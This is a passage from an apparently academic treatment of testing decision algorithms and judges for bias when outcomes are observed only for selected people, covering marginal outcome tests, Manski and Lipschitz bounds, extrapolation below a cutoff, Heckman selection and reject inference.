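Economists disagree about whether a gap in marginal outcomes shows bias. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) make the main criticism in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*. They argue that even if an auditor knew the marginal outcomes perfectly, what the auditor could conclude from them would depend on how the decision maker decides.

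Their example is a judge who releases a defendant when the risk of misconduct before trial is low enough. Suppose the judge accepts a risk of up to 30% if the defendant has a job to lose and up to 20% otherwise, regardless of race. If most of the white defendants the judge only just releases have jobs and most of the black ones don't, the misconduct rate in this marginal group will be close to 30% for white defendants and close to 20% for black defendants. An auditor would conclude that the judge held black defendants to a stricter standard, even though the judge applied the same rule to both groups.

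The test can also pass a biased judge. Suppose a second judge accepts 10 points less risk from black defendants than from white defendants with the same job status. If this judge's marginal white defendants don't have jobs and the marginal black defendants do, both groups will have a misconduct rate of 20%, and the judge will pass.

Canay and colleagues prove that when the acceptable risk can vary with traits the auditor doesn't see, any test result is compatible with any kind of judge, biased or not. This holds even if the unseen traits are uncorrelated with race. The test is valid if the judge's acceptable risk depends only on race and traits the auditor observes, because the gap in marginal outcomes then equals the gap between the risks the judge accepts for each race. Even then, the test can't distinguish prejudice from prediction errors or from other harms the judge considers.

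Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, replied with a different definition of bias, based on the judge's mandate, which in this case is to prevent misconduct. A judge is unbiased if the decisions could have come from ranking defendants by accurate predictions of misconduct, using some set of information that may include race, and applying one cutoff to everyone. Unequal marginal outcomes rule that out, whatever the judge knew. The judge who makes allowances for people with jobs is pursuing a goal outside the mandate, so the test correctly flags those decisions under this definition.

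Hull also points out that the critics' definition requires an auditor to specify what the judge knew. A judge might forget to ask some useful questions but predict accurately from the answers to the rest, and hold everyone to the same standard. Hull's test clears this judge, but under the critics' approach the test would be uninformative because the judge's errors vary with the answers to the forgotten questions.

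In the revised version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2024, Canay and colleagues say that changing the definition of bias changes the question. Becker was thinking of workers who were identical apart from their group, whereas the people at a judge's two margins may differ in many ways. Much of this dispute is therefore about what to call bias. Neither side thinks a gap in marginal outcomes reveals a judge's motives.

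Hull's definition seems more natural for an algorithm with a recorded score, because the algorithm's mandate is explicit and it has no separate preference for people with jobs. Hull shows that a marginal outcome test of such an algorithm measures the calibration gap between the groups at the cutoff. The test doesn't measure the gap at other scores, which is why the unequal case passes.

The criticism still partly holds, because an algorithm's errors can vary with traits other than the group. Suppose InstaJob underrates newcomers to an industry. At a score of 0.5, newcomers of either gender respond at 60% and everyone else at 50%. If half the men but only a fifth of the women in the marginal bin are newcomers, men respond at 55% and women at 52%. The algorithm fails the gender test, although it treats male and female newcomers the same. Raising all men's scores by 3 points would close the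 gap, but it would leave female newcomers underrated and overrate experienced men. Correcting newcomers' scores would be better.

### Doing without the margin

Gaebler and Goel combine selection rates with success rates, so they don't need to identify marginal cases. Their method also works when decision makers don't follow a strict cutoff, as long as people with better prospects are more likely to be selected and the groups' selection patterns differ in a regular way. It needs no details about individuals, so it is easy to apply to public records. In data on 2.8 million police stops in California in 2022, it indicated that 33 of 56 agencies discriminated against black people in searches, and 32 against Hispanic people. Comparing success rates alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than black people, a result the researchers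 find hard to reconcile with earlier work.

The combined test can fail when one group is much easier to predict than the other. In one hypothetical example, a bank lends to everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay. It lends to 50% of the red group, of whom 62% repay, and to 38% of the blue group, of whom 67% repay. Blue applicants get fewer loans and repay more often, so the test indicates discrimination where there is none. This happens because the blue group's chances of repaying are more spread out, with more people far from the cutoff on both sides.

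To see how often this happens, Gaebler and Goel checked data from lending, law school admissions, bail and policing, and found that their assumption held approximately in all four. The lending check was itself affected by selective labels. When they simulated decisions based on these data, the test was almost always right if it indicated discrimination, but it was sometimes inconclusive, especially when the groups' underlying success rates were far apart. It also doesn't measure how large the discrimination is. For InstaJob, where the scores and the cutoff are known, the marginal test makes better use of the data.

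### What accurate predictions leave out

A decision maker can pass a marginal outcome test while treating people differently by group, if group averages help to predict the outcome and the decision maker uses them accurately. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and it may be illegal even when the predictions are right. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attribute about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and black defendants in New York City to discrimination, and find evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination. They conclude that outcome tests can't rule out every violation of US anti-discrimination law.

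Hull takes an example from a study of Texas state troopers by Feigenberg and Miller. The troopers passed the marginal test although they searched minority drivers more often. Given what the researchers could observe about the drivers, a typical trooper seemed to choose whom to search more or less at random, but at a higher rate for minorities. Random searches find contraband at each group's average rate. If those averages are similar, the marginal outcomes are too, no matter how many more innocent minority drivers the troopers search.

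### LinkedIn's 2023 framework

LinkedIn later made this kind of test part of a company-wide policy. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) divides fairness into "equal AI treatment", which is the responsibility of the engineers who build a model, and "product equity", which covers wider efforts to help disadvantaged groups. When an algorithm allocates scarce opportunities, equal treatment by default means predictive parity, under which people with the same score should have the same average outcome, whatever their group. This is the People You May Know standard, which applies at every score, rather than the InstaJob standard, which applies only at the cutoff.

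Under the framework, engineers first look for the cause of a gap and try remedies that don't use demographic data. They may adjust scores by gender only if those remedies fail. This order helps prevent the mistake in the newcomer example. In the case study, a feature called People Also Viewed had underrated women, with a parity gap of 13.3%. The best combination of additional features reduced it only to 10.7%. Recalibrating the scores separately for men and women eliminated the gap in tests on past data. In a live experiment, it narrowed the gap and raised clicks and other actions on profiles by 2%. The team also checked whether showing more women exposed them to unwanted contact. Women accepted 23% of connection requests, up from 20%, and reported slightly fewer of them.

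Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that parity at each score can leave a problem undetected when members of a group have rarely used the site and most of their outcomes are therefore missing. A model that satisfies predictive parity may then give the group's members, including highly qualified ones, scores near zero and hardly ever show them. They suggest setting aside a share of sessions, 5% in their example, to show people for whom the model's predictions are uncertain.

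The framework assigns this remedy to product equity, beyond what equal AI treatment requires. That classification is awkward because Yu and Saint-Jacques define algorithmic bias as giving equally qualified members unequal opportunities, and the model does this if the people who never appear are as qualified as those who do. This happens to group B's members at a score of 0.4 in the unequal case, but an engineer who checked every score with recorded outcomes would report that the model treats them equally.

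## Bounding the missing responses

The records fit both the equal case and the unequal case of the running example, but they rule out some others. For example, group B has 3,000 members below the cutoff, so it can't have more than 3,000 would-be responders there. An auditor can use facts like this to calculate bounds on a missing response rate, the lowest and highest values that fit the data and the stated assumptions, instead of choosing a single value. Economists call this approach partial identification. Adding an assumption can narrow the bounds, and a reader who rejects the assumption can still use the bounds calculated without it.

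### What the range of the outcome gives

The simplest bounds use only the fact that a response rate can't be below 0 or above 1. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski 1988, published in a journal in 1989) illustrates them with a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. In December 1985, researchers interviewed 106 homeless men. Six months later they could find only 64 of them, 21 of whom had a home. The share of all 106 men who had a home was therefore between 21/106 (20%), if none of the other 42 did, and 63/106 (59%), if all of them did. The bounds for women were wider, 10% to 65%, because the researchers found only 14 of 31.

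The same reasoning works for any outcome between 0 and 1. Suppose a share p of a group has recorded outcomes, with an average of r. The average for the whole group is then at least p × r and at most p × r + (1 − p). The width of the bounds is 1 − p, the share of people with no recorded outcome, whatever the recorded outcomes are.

Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, applied the idea to treatments, and statisticians often call such ranges Manski bounds. The arithmetic is simple, yet it took a long time to arrive. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, attributes the delay partly to a fixation on single answers and a belief that bounds would be uninformative.

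Below a strict cutoff, the range alone is uninformative. Nobody with a score of 0.4 has a recorded treated response, so p is zero and the bounds on each group's response rate are 0 and 1. The difference between the groups, B minus A, could be anything from −1 to 1.

Quantities that cover the whole group have narrower bounds, because outcomes are observed for the half of its members who got an alert. B's true positive rate is the share of its would-be responders who got an alert. It equals 1,800 / (1,800 + M), where M is the number of would-be responders below the cutoff. M can be anything from 0 to 3,000, so the rate is between 0.375 and 1.

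### Responses that never fall as the score rises

A second assumption is that candidates with higher scores respond at least as often, on average, as candidates with lower scores in the same group. Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, give the general form of this assumption, usually called monotonicity, and show that it applies to missing outcomes. Let m(s) be a group's treated response rate at score s, and c the cutoff. For any score s below the cutoff,

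0 ≤ m(s) ≤ m(c)

At a score of 0.4, each group's response rate is therefore between 0 and 0.5, and the B-minus-A gap is between −0.5 and 0.5. At most half of B's 3,000 unnotified members would respond, so M is at most 1,500 and the true positive rate is between 0.545 and 1.

The assumption seems mild, since a score is meant to rank people by how likely they are to respond. Part of it is also testable. Yu and Saint-Jacques check that the marginal bin has the lowest average outcome, which tests monotonicity above the cutoff.

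Below the cutoff, though, an auditor who assumes monotonicity rules out a problem without checking for it. LinkedIn's 2023 framework warns about highly qualified people with scores near zero. If enough of a group's low scorers are like that, the group's response rate could be higher at a score of 0.2 than at 0.5.

The estimated upper bound is the lowest of the response rates observed in the bins at and above the cutoff. The lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, and Manski and Pepper warn that this makes the estimated bounds too narrow.

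Manski and Pepper also consider a different assumption, that treatment never lowers anyone's outcome. For job alerts, this means that everyone who applies without an alert would also have applied with one. The number of applications from unnotified candidates is then a minimum for the number of missing responses. B has at least 150 would-be responders below the cutoff and A has at least 300, so B's true positive rate can't exceed 92% and A's can't exceed 86%. If the assumption holds, these same two figures are valid upper limits, though they are misleading as estimates of the true positive rate.

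### Limiting how fast responses can change

Monotonicity allows a response rate of 50% at the cutoff to drop to zero at the next score down. Few people would believe that, but ruling it out requires a numerical limit on how much the rate can change between scores. Manski explains in the 1992 paper why assuming that the response rate varies smoothly isn't enough. Smoothness means that people with nearby scores respond at nearby rates, but it doesn't specify whether 0.4 counts as near 0.5.

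A Lipschitz assumption, named after the mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, supplies the number. It says that the response rate changes by at most L per unit of score. If L is 1, a difference of 0.1 in the score can change the response rate by at most 10 percentage points. For a score s below the cutoff,

m(c) − L × (c − s) ≤ m(s) ≤ m(c) + L × (c − s)

with 0 and 1 still as outer limits. Every score above the cutoff gives a similar pair of limits, but with a single score they are never tighter than those from the cutoff itself. The marginal bin therefore contributes all that the treated candidates can contribute, apart from showing which values of L are too small.

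With L = 1, the response rate at 0.4 is between 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Adding monotonicity lowers the upper limit to 0.5. The two groups have the same recorded treated response rates, so they have the same bounds.

| Assumptions | Response rate at 0.4, each group | B-minus-A gap at 0.4 | True positive rate, each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range only | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.375 to 1 |
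| Monotonicity | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.545 to 1 |
| L = 1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.462 to 0.667 |
| Monotonicity and L = 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.545 to 0.667 |

Even under both assumptions, the bounds widen with distance from the cutoff.

| Score | Response rate, each group | Possible B-minus-A gap | Gap in the equal case | Gap in the unequal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
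| 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 |

Both cases are consistent with every assumption. At 0.4, the unequal case is the most extreme that the last pair of assumptions allows, with A at the bottom of its range and B at the top. B's true positive rate is 0.667 in the equal case and 0.571 in the unequal case, and both values are also within the bounds.

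Changing L would not separate the cases. Under monotonicity and a Lipschitz limit, the gap between two groups at score s is within L × (c − s) of their gap at the cutoff. In the running example, the gap at the cutoff is zero, so the bounds always include zero and extend equally far in both directions. They limit the size of any hidden bias but can't show whether one exists.

The bounds are more useful when the marginal test finds a gap. Suppose, as in an earlier illustration of the InstaJob audit, that the cutoff is 0.50 and that 54% of men and 50% of women with that score respond. With monotonicity and L = 1, men must respond at a higher rate than women with the same score down to 0.46. Yu and Saint-Jacques infer that InstaJob passed over some men who were better qualified than women it notified, which holds under weaker assumptions. Men at 0.49 respond at a rate of at least 0.54 − 0.01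 × L, which is above the 0.50 rate for women at the cutoff for any L below 4.

### Testing the bounds on data with known answers

Real systems often use many features rather than one score. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, extend the Lipschitz bounds to such data. They use the records of one decision rule to estimate how well another would have done, which is called off-policy evaluation. They estimate the result in the usual way where the old rule sometimes took the action that the new rule would take, and calculate bounds where it never did.

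The method needs a measure of distance d between any two people, based on their features, and a model μ of treated responses, fitted to the people who got the treatment. The lowest expected response for an untreated person i is then

the largest value, over all treated people j, of μ(j) − L × d(i, j)

or zero if that is negative. The upper bound is the smallest value of μ(j) + L × d(i, j), or one if that is smaller. Averaging these limits over everyone the new rule would newly treat gives the bounds on its results.

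Untreated people also have to respond at similar rates to one another, but Khan and colleagues prove that the formula doesn't need to check this. The direct distance from a treated person to an untreated one is never longer than a detour through someone else, so the direct limit is always at least as tight. The formula takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of people, while checking every pair with a general-purpose method could take a number proportional to the fifth power. Even unlimited data could not give narrower bounds under the same assumptions. The formula can fail if the analyst adds monotonicity and there are several features, but it still works with a single score and one cutoff.

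Khan and colleagues tested the bounds on a standard yeast classification dataset with 1,299 records in four classes. In their simulation, a decision rule guesses each record's class at random, using probabilities from a fitted model, and a correct guess counts as a success. The new rule can pick classes with a probability below 5%, which the old rule never picks. The dataset includes the correct classes, so they knew the new rule's true success rate. The table shows how often the bounds contained that rate, allowing an error of 0.01.

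| Assumption | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| L = 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| L = 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| L = 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
| Range only | 75% | 96% | 99% |

The range assumption is true by construction here, so the misses in the last row come from sampling error in the part of the result that the old rule's records cover. The failures at L = 1 and L = 2 occurred because the fitted responses changed faster than L allowed. This left no bounds at all, which the researchers counted as a miss. The data almost never contradicted L = 2 with 5,000 records but did so 89% of the time with 10,000, so a value of L that is too small can look acceptable until the sample gets large. Larger values are safer but constrain the missing responses less. At L = 5, two records that differ by 0.2 on a single feature place no limit on each other's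 responses.

In a second simulation with the yeast data, Khan and colleagues compared their bounds with those of an earlier method by Eli Ben-Michael and others. They simplified each feature to two values and set L to 1. The earlier method's bounds were 43% to 58% wider, depending on the sample size, because it starts from a cautious margin of error around the whole response curve. That margin is helpful for choosing a new rule but isn't necessary for evaluating a given one.

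Their other experiment more closely resembles moving a cutoff. For ten days in May 2009, Yahoo picked the featured article on its front page at random and recorded who clicked. Khan and colleagues took one hour of this data, 16,628 visits, and pretended that Yahoo had used a cutoff of 0.5 on one of the user features. Users above the cutoff could see any article, while those at or below it saw only articles from the half that the researchers expected to do well. Using only the visits that fit this rule, they estimated the click rate under lower cutoffs, from 0.25 to 0.4. These visits included no responses to the less promising articles from users between the new cutoff and 0.5.

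Because Yahoo had actually chosen the articles at random, the researchers could compare their results with the full data. Filling the gap with the fitted model's predictions overestimated the click rate. The Lipschitz bounds allowed for this error and were wider at cutoffs where the model was further off. With L = 1, they were 73.5% narrower than the range-only bounds at a cutoff of 0.25 and 91.5% narrower at 0.4. For larger values of L, they consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the full data.

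Khan and colleagues don't give confidence intervals for their bounds, because the estimates converge too slowly for the standard methods to apply.

### Choosing a rule by its worst case

Bounds can also guide the choice of a new decision rule. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies the Public Safety Assessment, which helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whom to release before trial. One part of the assessment flags people who may commit a new violent crime. It adds up points for risk factors such as a pending charge or earlier convictions and flags anyone with 4 or more. The cutoff is strict, so nobody with 3 points has a flag.

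The data came from a field experiment that randomized whether the judge saw the assessment. Judges saw it in 948 of the 1,891 cases. The experiment did not vary the assessment's contents, so there was still no overlap between people with and without a flag.

Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed limits on how outcomes can vary with the risk factors. For each possible new rule, they worked out all the expected results consistent with those limits and the data, then chose the rule with the best worst case. The method keeps the existing rule unless a change improves on it even in the worst case. With a finite sample, the analyst can cap the probability of choosing a rule that is worse than the existing one.

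The safe rule classified more people as low risk if the harm attributed to a violent crime was low enough, and reverted to the existing flag if it was high. The data were too noisy to support any change to the assessment's overall recommendation, which is either release on a signature or cash bail.

This caution is a drawback in an audit, because the method may keep a cutoff only for lack of data about the alternative, which is no evidence that the cutoff is fair. Suppose LinkedIn used the method to decide whether to move an alert from a member of A with a score of 0.5 to a member of B with a score of 0.4. Under monotonicity and L = 1, the new recipient's chance of responding is between 40% and 50%, compared with a known 50% for the old one. The move can't raise the chance of a response and might lower it, so the safe rule leaves the alert where it is. It does so even in the unequal case,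 where the two candidates are equally qualified.

### Bounds that still need overlap

Both methods are for data without overlap. Some other methods for selective labels also produce bounds but fail under a strict cutoff.

In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Ashesh Rambachan, Amanda Coston and Edward Kennedy let the analyst set a limit on how much average outcomes can differ between treated and untreated people who look alike in the data. If 10% of approved borrowers of a certain type default, and the analyst believes that similar people without a loan would default at a rate no lower and at most 5 percentage points higher, the missing rate is between 10% and 15%. From such limits, the researchers derive bounds on an algorithm's average error, its true and false positive rates, and differences in these measures between groups.

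They applied the method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. When they assumed no hidden differences between people with and without a loan, a benchmark credit score looked more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated a "breakdown" level, the amount of hidden difference at which this disparity would disappear, so that readers can judge whether that much difference is plausible.

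The method assumes overlap, so it can't be used at a score of 0.4, where there is no recorded treated response rate to add 5 points to. The Lipschitz bounds avoid this problem by comparing people with different scores, but they depend on how far apart those scores are.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Yiqi Liu, Francesca Molinari and Amilcar Velez ask whether an algorithm could be replaced by a better one. They judge each algorithm by its error rate in each of two groups and the difference between the groups' selection rates. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other does at least as well on all three measures and better on at least one.

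Missing outcomes make this hard to check because they affect the error rates of the existing algorithm and of every alternative. The researchers fill in each missing outcome with the value that makes the existing decision correct, which is the most favorable assumption for the existing algorithm. If an alternative still performs better, they can construct a single algorithm that makes fewer errors in both groups, without a larger difference in selection rates, whatever the missing outcomes are.

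That conclusion doesn't require knowing how people were selected, but its proof requires some recorded successes and some recorded failures for every combination of features, which rules out a strict cutoff. The paper's other main result, which identifies the frontier exactly, also requires overlap. Under a strict cutoff, the filling-in step would also count everyone below it as a non-responder, so no rival could do better by notifying any of them.

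### Choosing L

The Lipschitz bounds work under a strict cutoff, but they are only as reliable as the chosen L. Data from the treated candidates set a minimum for L. In the running example, response rates above the cutoff rise by 1 per unit of score, so any L below 1 contradicts the data. A real sample can only estimate this minimum. With 1,000 candidates per bin, the estimated slope between the bins at 0.5 and 0.6 has a margin of error of about 0.4.

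Data from above the cutoff cannot show that the same L holds below it. Khan and colleagues point out that responses may vary much more sharply where nobody got the treatment, and that choosing an L above the minimum takes a subjective judgment. Manski made the same point about extrapolation in general in 1992. Researchers can discover that a model fails where they have data, but failure elsewhere is "inherently not detectable". The only remedies are to argue about plausibility or to collect new data, for instance from a period when the cutoff was lower.

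The choice of L can also favor one answer to the fairness question. In the running example, candidates at the cutoff respond at exactly the rate their score predicts. With L = 1, the lowest possible response rate at scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 therefore equals the score itself. This rules out any overrating of either group below the cutoff but still allows a good deal of underrating. With L = 2 and monotonicity, the response rate at 0.4 can be as low as 0.3, the gap between the groups can be up to 20 points in either direction, and the upper limit on the true positive rate rises from 0.667 to 0.818.

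Results in other fields can be just as sensitive to the assumptions. In *How Do Right-To-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates*, Manski and Pepper used similar limits on variation to study US laws on carrying guns. They couldn't tell whether the laws increased or decreased crime under some assumptions, but found that the laws increased some crimes and decreased others under different ones.

Khan and colleagues therefore suggest starting from the conclusion that matters and finding which values of L would support it, rather than committing to one L in advance. In the Yahoo experiment, someone who wanted a click rate of at least 4.5% before lowering the cutoff to 0.3 could be sure of that rate only if L was at most 0.5. They would then have to judge whether an L that small is believable.

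In the running example, an auditor who also assumes monotonicity needs an L of 0.5 or less to conclude that the gap at 0.4 is at most 5 points. The responses above the cutoff rule that out, unless there is some reason to think that the curve flattens below it. At a score of 0.49, an L of 1 is enough to conclude that the gap is at most 1 point. The bounds can therefore support a small reduction in the cutoff much better than a claim about everyone below it.

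An auditor could get narrower bounds by assuming that both groups have the same response curve. But this assumption sets the gap below the cutoff to zero, so the algorithm passes in both the equal and the unequal case. An analyst can accidentally make this assumption by leaving group membership out of the features and so fitting one curve to everyone. The resulting bounds apply to the average candidate at each score. They may be good for predicting how many applications a lower cutoff would bring, but they don't show whether A and B would respond differently. A fairness test needs a separate curve and separate bounds for each group, and the auditor has to defend the choice of L for each one.

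## Extending the pattern of treated candidates below the cutoff

Bounds give the auditor a range of possible response rates. To get a single figure, the auditor has to assume that the pattern among treated candidates continues below the cutoff in some specific way.

### A fitted curve

The simplest method is to fit a curve to the treated response rates and read off its values at lower scores. It needs only the treated candidates' scores and responses and a choice of curve shape. In the running example, a straight line through 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 predicts response rates of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 at the three scores below the cutoff, for both groups. These predictions are correct in the equal case. In the unequal case, they are correct for group A but 10, 15 and 20 percentage points too low for group B, and the auditor reports no disparity.

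The auditor can check the line where there are data, for instance by fitting it only to scores of 0.6 and 0.7 and seeing whether it predicts the 50% response rate at 0.5. In both cases, the line predicts that rate correctly. This check could have shown that the line had the wrong shape, but it can't show whether the line is right at 0.4.

Fitting a more flexible curve makes the estimates much noisier. With 1,000 candidates per bin, the margin of error for the prediction at 0.4 is about 5 points with a straight line and about 13 points with a quadratic curve. At 0.2, the margins are about 9 and 58 points.

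Angrist and Rokkanen (2015) faced this problem in *Wanna Get Away?* when they studied how applicants who missed the cutoff for O'Bryant would have done with an offer. O'Bryant is the least selective of Boston's three exam schools, which are public schools that rank applicants on an admissions test and their grades. The paper's *Online Appendix* (2015) gives the results of fitting curves to the later math scores of 1,559 ninth-grade applicants. The table shows the estimated effect of an offer, in standard deviations of the math score, by how many percentiles an applicant fell below the cutoff.

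| Shape of curve | 1 below | 5 below | 10 below | 15 below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Quadratic | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Cubic | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.06 | −0.36 |

One percentile below the cutoff, the different curves give roughly the same estimate. Fifteen percentiles below, the estimated effect of an offer is near zero, large and positive, or somewhat negative, depending on the curve, and the cubic estimate has a margin of error of 3.4 standard deviations. The observed scores looked nearly linear on each side of the cutoff, so the researchers had some reason to hope that the more flexible curves would agree with the straight line.

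### The slope at the cutoff

A more cautious approach uses the curve only where it meets the cutoff. If m(s) is a group's treated response rate at score s and c is the cutoff, then for scores slightly below c,

m(s) ≈ m(c) − (c − s) × (slope of m at c)

Dong and Lewbel (2015), in *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, developed this idea for treatment effects. A regression discontinuity study compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it and attributes the jump in outcomes to the treatment. Dong and Lewbel show that the change in slope at the cutoff measures how fast the treatment effect changes with the score.

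They applied the method to the Adams Scholarship, which waives tuition at public colleges in Massachusetts for students whose test scores pass a threshold. Among 18,456 students within 10 test points of the threshold, qualifying raised the chance of choosing a four-year public college by 8.1 percentage points. That effect shrank by 1.9 percentage points for each additional test point. The formula predicts that if the state lowered the threshold by two test points, the effect on students at the new threshold would be about 12 percentage points.

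Nobody observed such a change, so the prediction has not been tested directly. Dong and Lewbel point to an earlier study by Joshua Goodman, which compared the first students eligible for the scholarship with the previous year's class and also found a stronger response among weaker students. But all the scholarship winners in that comparison had passed the threshold.

The method assumes that the curves have no sudden bend at the cutoff. Predicting the effect of a new cutoff also requires local policy invariance, the assumption that a person's response at a given score doesn't change when the cutoff moves slightly. This could fail for job alerts, because a lower cutoff means more applicants, which can put some people off applying.

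In the running example, the slope at the cutoff is 1 for both groups, so the prediction at 0.4 is again 0.40 for both. If straight lines join the response rates in the unequal case, B's curve bends at the cutoff, which the method assumes does not happen. If the bend were at 0.49 instead, that assumption would hold, but the prediction at 0.4 would still be 10 points too low.

The slope can reveal a disparity that the marginal test misses. Suppose B's treated response rates were 50%, 55% and 60% at scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The groups would be equal in the marginal bin, but B's slope would be half of A's, and the formula would predict response rates of 45% for B and 40% for A at a score of 0.4. In this example, though, the groups already differ at 0.6 and 0.7, and the slope would not reveal a difference that exists only below the cutoff.

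### Other information about the candidates

Angrist and Rokkanen's main method drops the curve and uses other facts about each applicant, such as earlier test results. Call these facts x. The method assumes that, among people with the same x, the score has no further connection with the outcome:

average Y(1) given score and x = average Y(1) given x

and the same for Y(0). It also needs overlap in x, so that for every value of x some people are above the cutoff and some below. An applicant who missed the cutoff would then have done as well, on average, as admitted applicants with the same x.

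This method can detect a disparity that exists only below the cutoff. Suppose the auditor of the running example also knows who has applied for a similar job before. Among notified members of B, 70% of past applicants respond and 20% of the others do, whatever their score. The auditor can then predict B's response rate at any score from the share of past applicants among B's members at that score.

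| Score | Past applicants in B, equal case | Predicted rate | Past applicants in B, unequal case | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

The records now have a new column, so they differ between the two cases. In this version of the unequal case, members of B at 0.4 have the same mix of past applicants as members at 0.5, but the algorithm does not account for this.

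The assumption can be partly tested. If x makes the score irrelevant, outcomes shouldn't vary with the score among admitted applicants with the same x, or among rejected applicants with the same x. In Boston, x consisted of earlier state test results and demographic data. For seventh-grade applicants, the score still predicted later results in seven of eight such tests, so the assumption failed. For ninth-grade applicants, it did so in only one of eight, although two of those tests had only about 50 students each. Angrist and Rokkanen suggest that this is because the ninth-grade applicants had recent state test results, from seventh and eighth grade, while the seventh-grade applicants had none since fourth grade.

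They therefore used the method only for ninth-grade applicants. For those up to 20 percentiles below O'Bryant's cutoff, they estimated that an offer would raise later scores by 0.16 standard deviations in math and 0.20 in English, close to the effects of 0.13 and 0.18 at the cutoff. They also checked the method by using x to estimate the effect at the cutoff, where the jump in outcomes gives an estimate without the assumption. The two estimates agreed within sampling error for ninth-grade applicants but differed significantly for seventh-grade applicants.

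These results are more convincing than the fitted curves, but a fairness audit needs evidence about Y(1) below the cutoff, where the test can check only Y(0). Suppose B has the equal-case mix at a score of 0.4, with 40% past applicants, but 80% of past applicants and 30% of the others would respond to an alert. The true response rate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50%, while the method predicts 40%. The test can still pass, because nothing has changed above the cutoff and B's application rate without an alert is 5% at every score.

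Finding a suitable x is also harder with an algorithm's score than with a school's ranking. If x includes every input to the score, there is no overlap, so the auditor must leave out an input that affects the score but is unrelated to the response. In Boston, earlier state test results predicted later ones better than the admissions ranking did. InstaJob's score, by contrast, is a prediction of the response itself, so it will often contain information that x lacks. The assumption is most believable when the auditor has good data that the algorithm didn't use.

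*Exam Schools, Ability, and the Effects of Affirmative Action* (Rokkanen, 2015) replaces x with an applicant's underlying ability, which nobody observes directly, and uses the admissions ranking and the other test results as imperfect measures of it. This requires a model of how each measure relates to ability, but not one set of records that captures everything relevant.

### Heckman's selection model

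All of these methods start from the people who got the treatment. James Heckman's selection model, published in 1979, also describes how they came to get it. A standard use is women's wages, which researchers observe only for women who have jobs. The model has two equations:

- selection: T = 1 if a × z + u is above zero
- response: Y(1) = b × x + e

Here z and x are recorded characteristics, while u and e stand for everything else that affects selection and response. If u and e are correlated, the treated people are unusual in ways that weren't recorded. Someone with an unpromising z who was still selected must have had a high u, and so probably has an unusual e. Heckman's method estimates each person's chance of selection and adds a correction term to the response equation. The term is large for people who were unlikely to be selected and close to zero for those who were nearly certain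 to be.

To separate the correction from the effect of x, researchers need a variable in z that affects selection but not the response. For wages, they have often used whether a woman has young children, on the debatable assumption that children affect whether she works but not what an employer would pay her. Without such a variable, the correction is only a curved function of x, and the estimate depends on assuming that u and e follow a normal distribution.

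With a strict cutoff, there is no such variable, because the score alone decides who gets an alert. The score can't serve as that variable, because responses rise with it. Everyone at 0.5 or above was certain to get an alert, so there is no u and the correction term is zero. Only the response equation remains, and it is a fitted curve. In the running example, it predicts 40% at a score of 0.4 for both groups in both cases.

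Some statisticians look for the opposite kind of variable, called a shadow variable, which predicts the response but has no influence on selection among people with the same response and the same other characteristics. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, explains why lenders' data rarely contain one. A lender that selects applicants by predicted repayment will use any characteristic that helps predict it, so that characteristic affects selection. Bücker reanalyzed a published study of a German bank that had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and seen 169 defaults. He found no usable shadow variable there or in a much larger dataset. The same reasoning applies to InstaJob. The method also requires every candidate to have some chance of selection, which a strict cutoff rules out.

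### Reject inference in credit scoring

For decades, lenders have tried to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. They have a commercial reason to do this, because a credit score built only on accepted borrowers may be inaccurate for applicants as a whole.

In *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), David Hand and William Henley reviewed methods for estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid, including extending a model of accepted applicants to them, and argued that none can work without added information. If the lender decided using only recorded characteristics, the accepted applicants show how people like them repay, and the rejected applicants' characteristics add no information about repayment. If the lender also used something unrecorded, accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded characteristics may repay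 differently, and the records don't show by how much.

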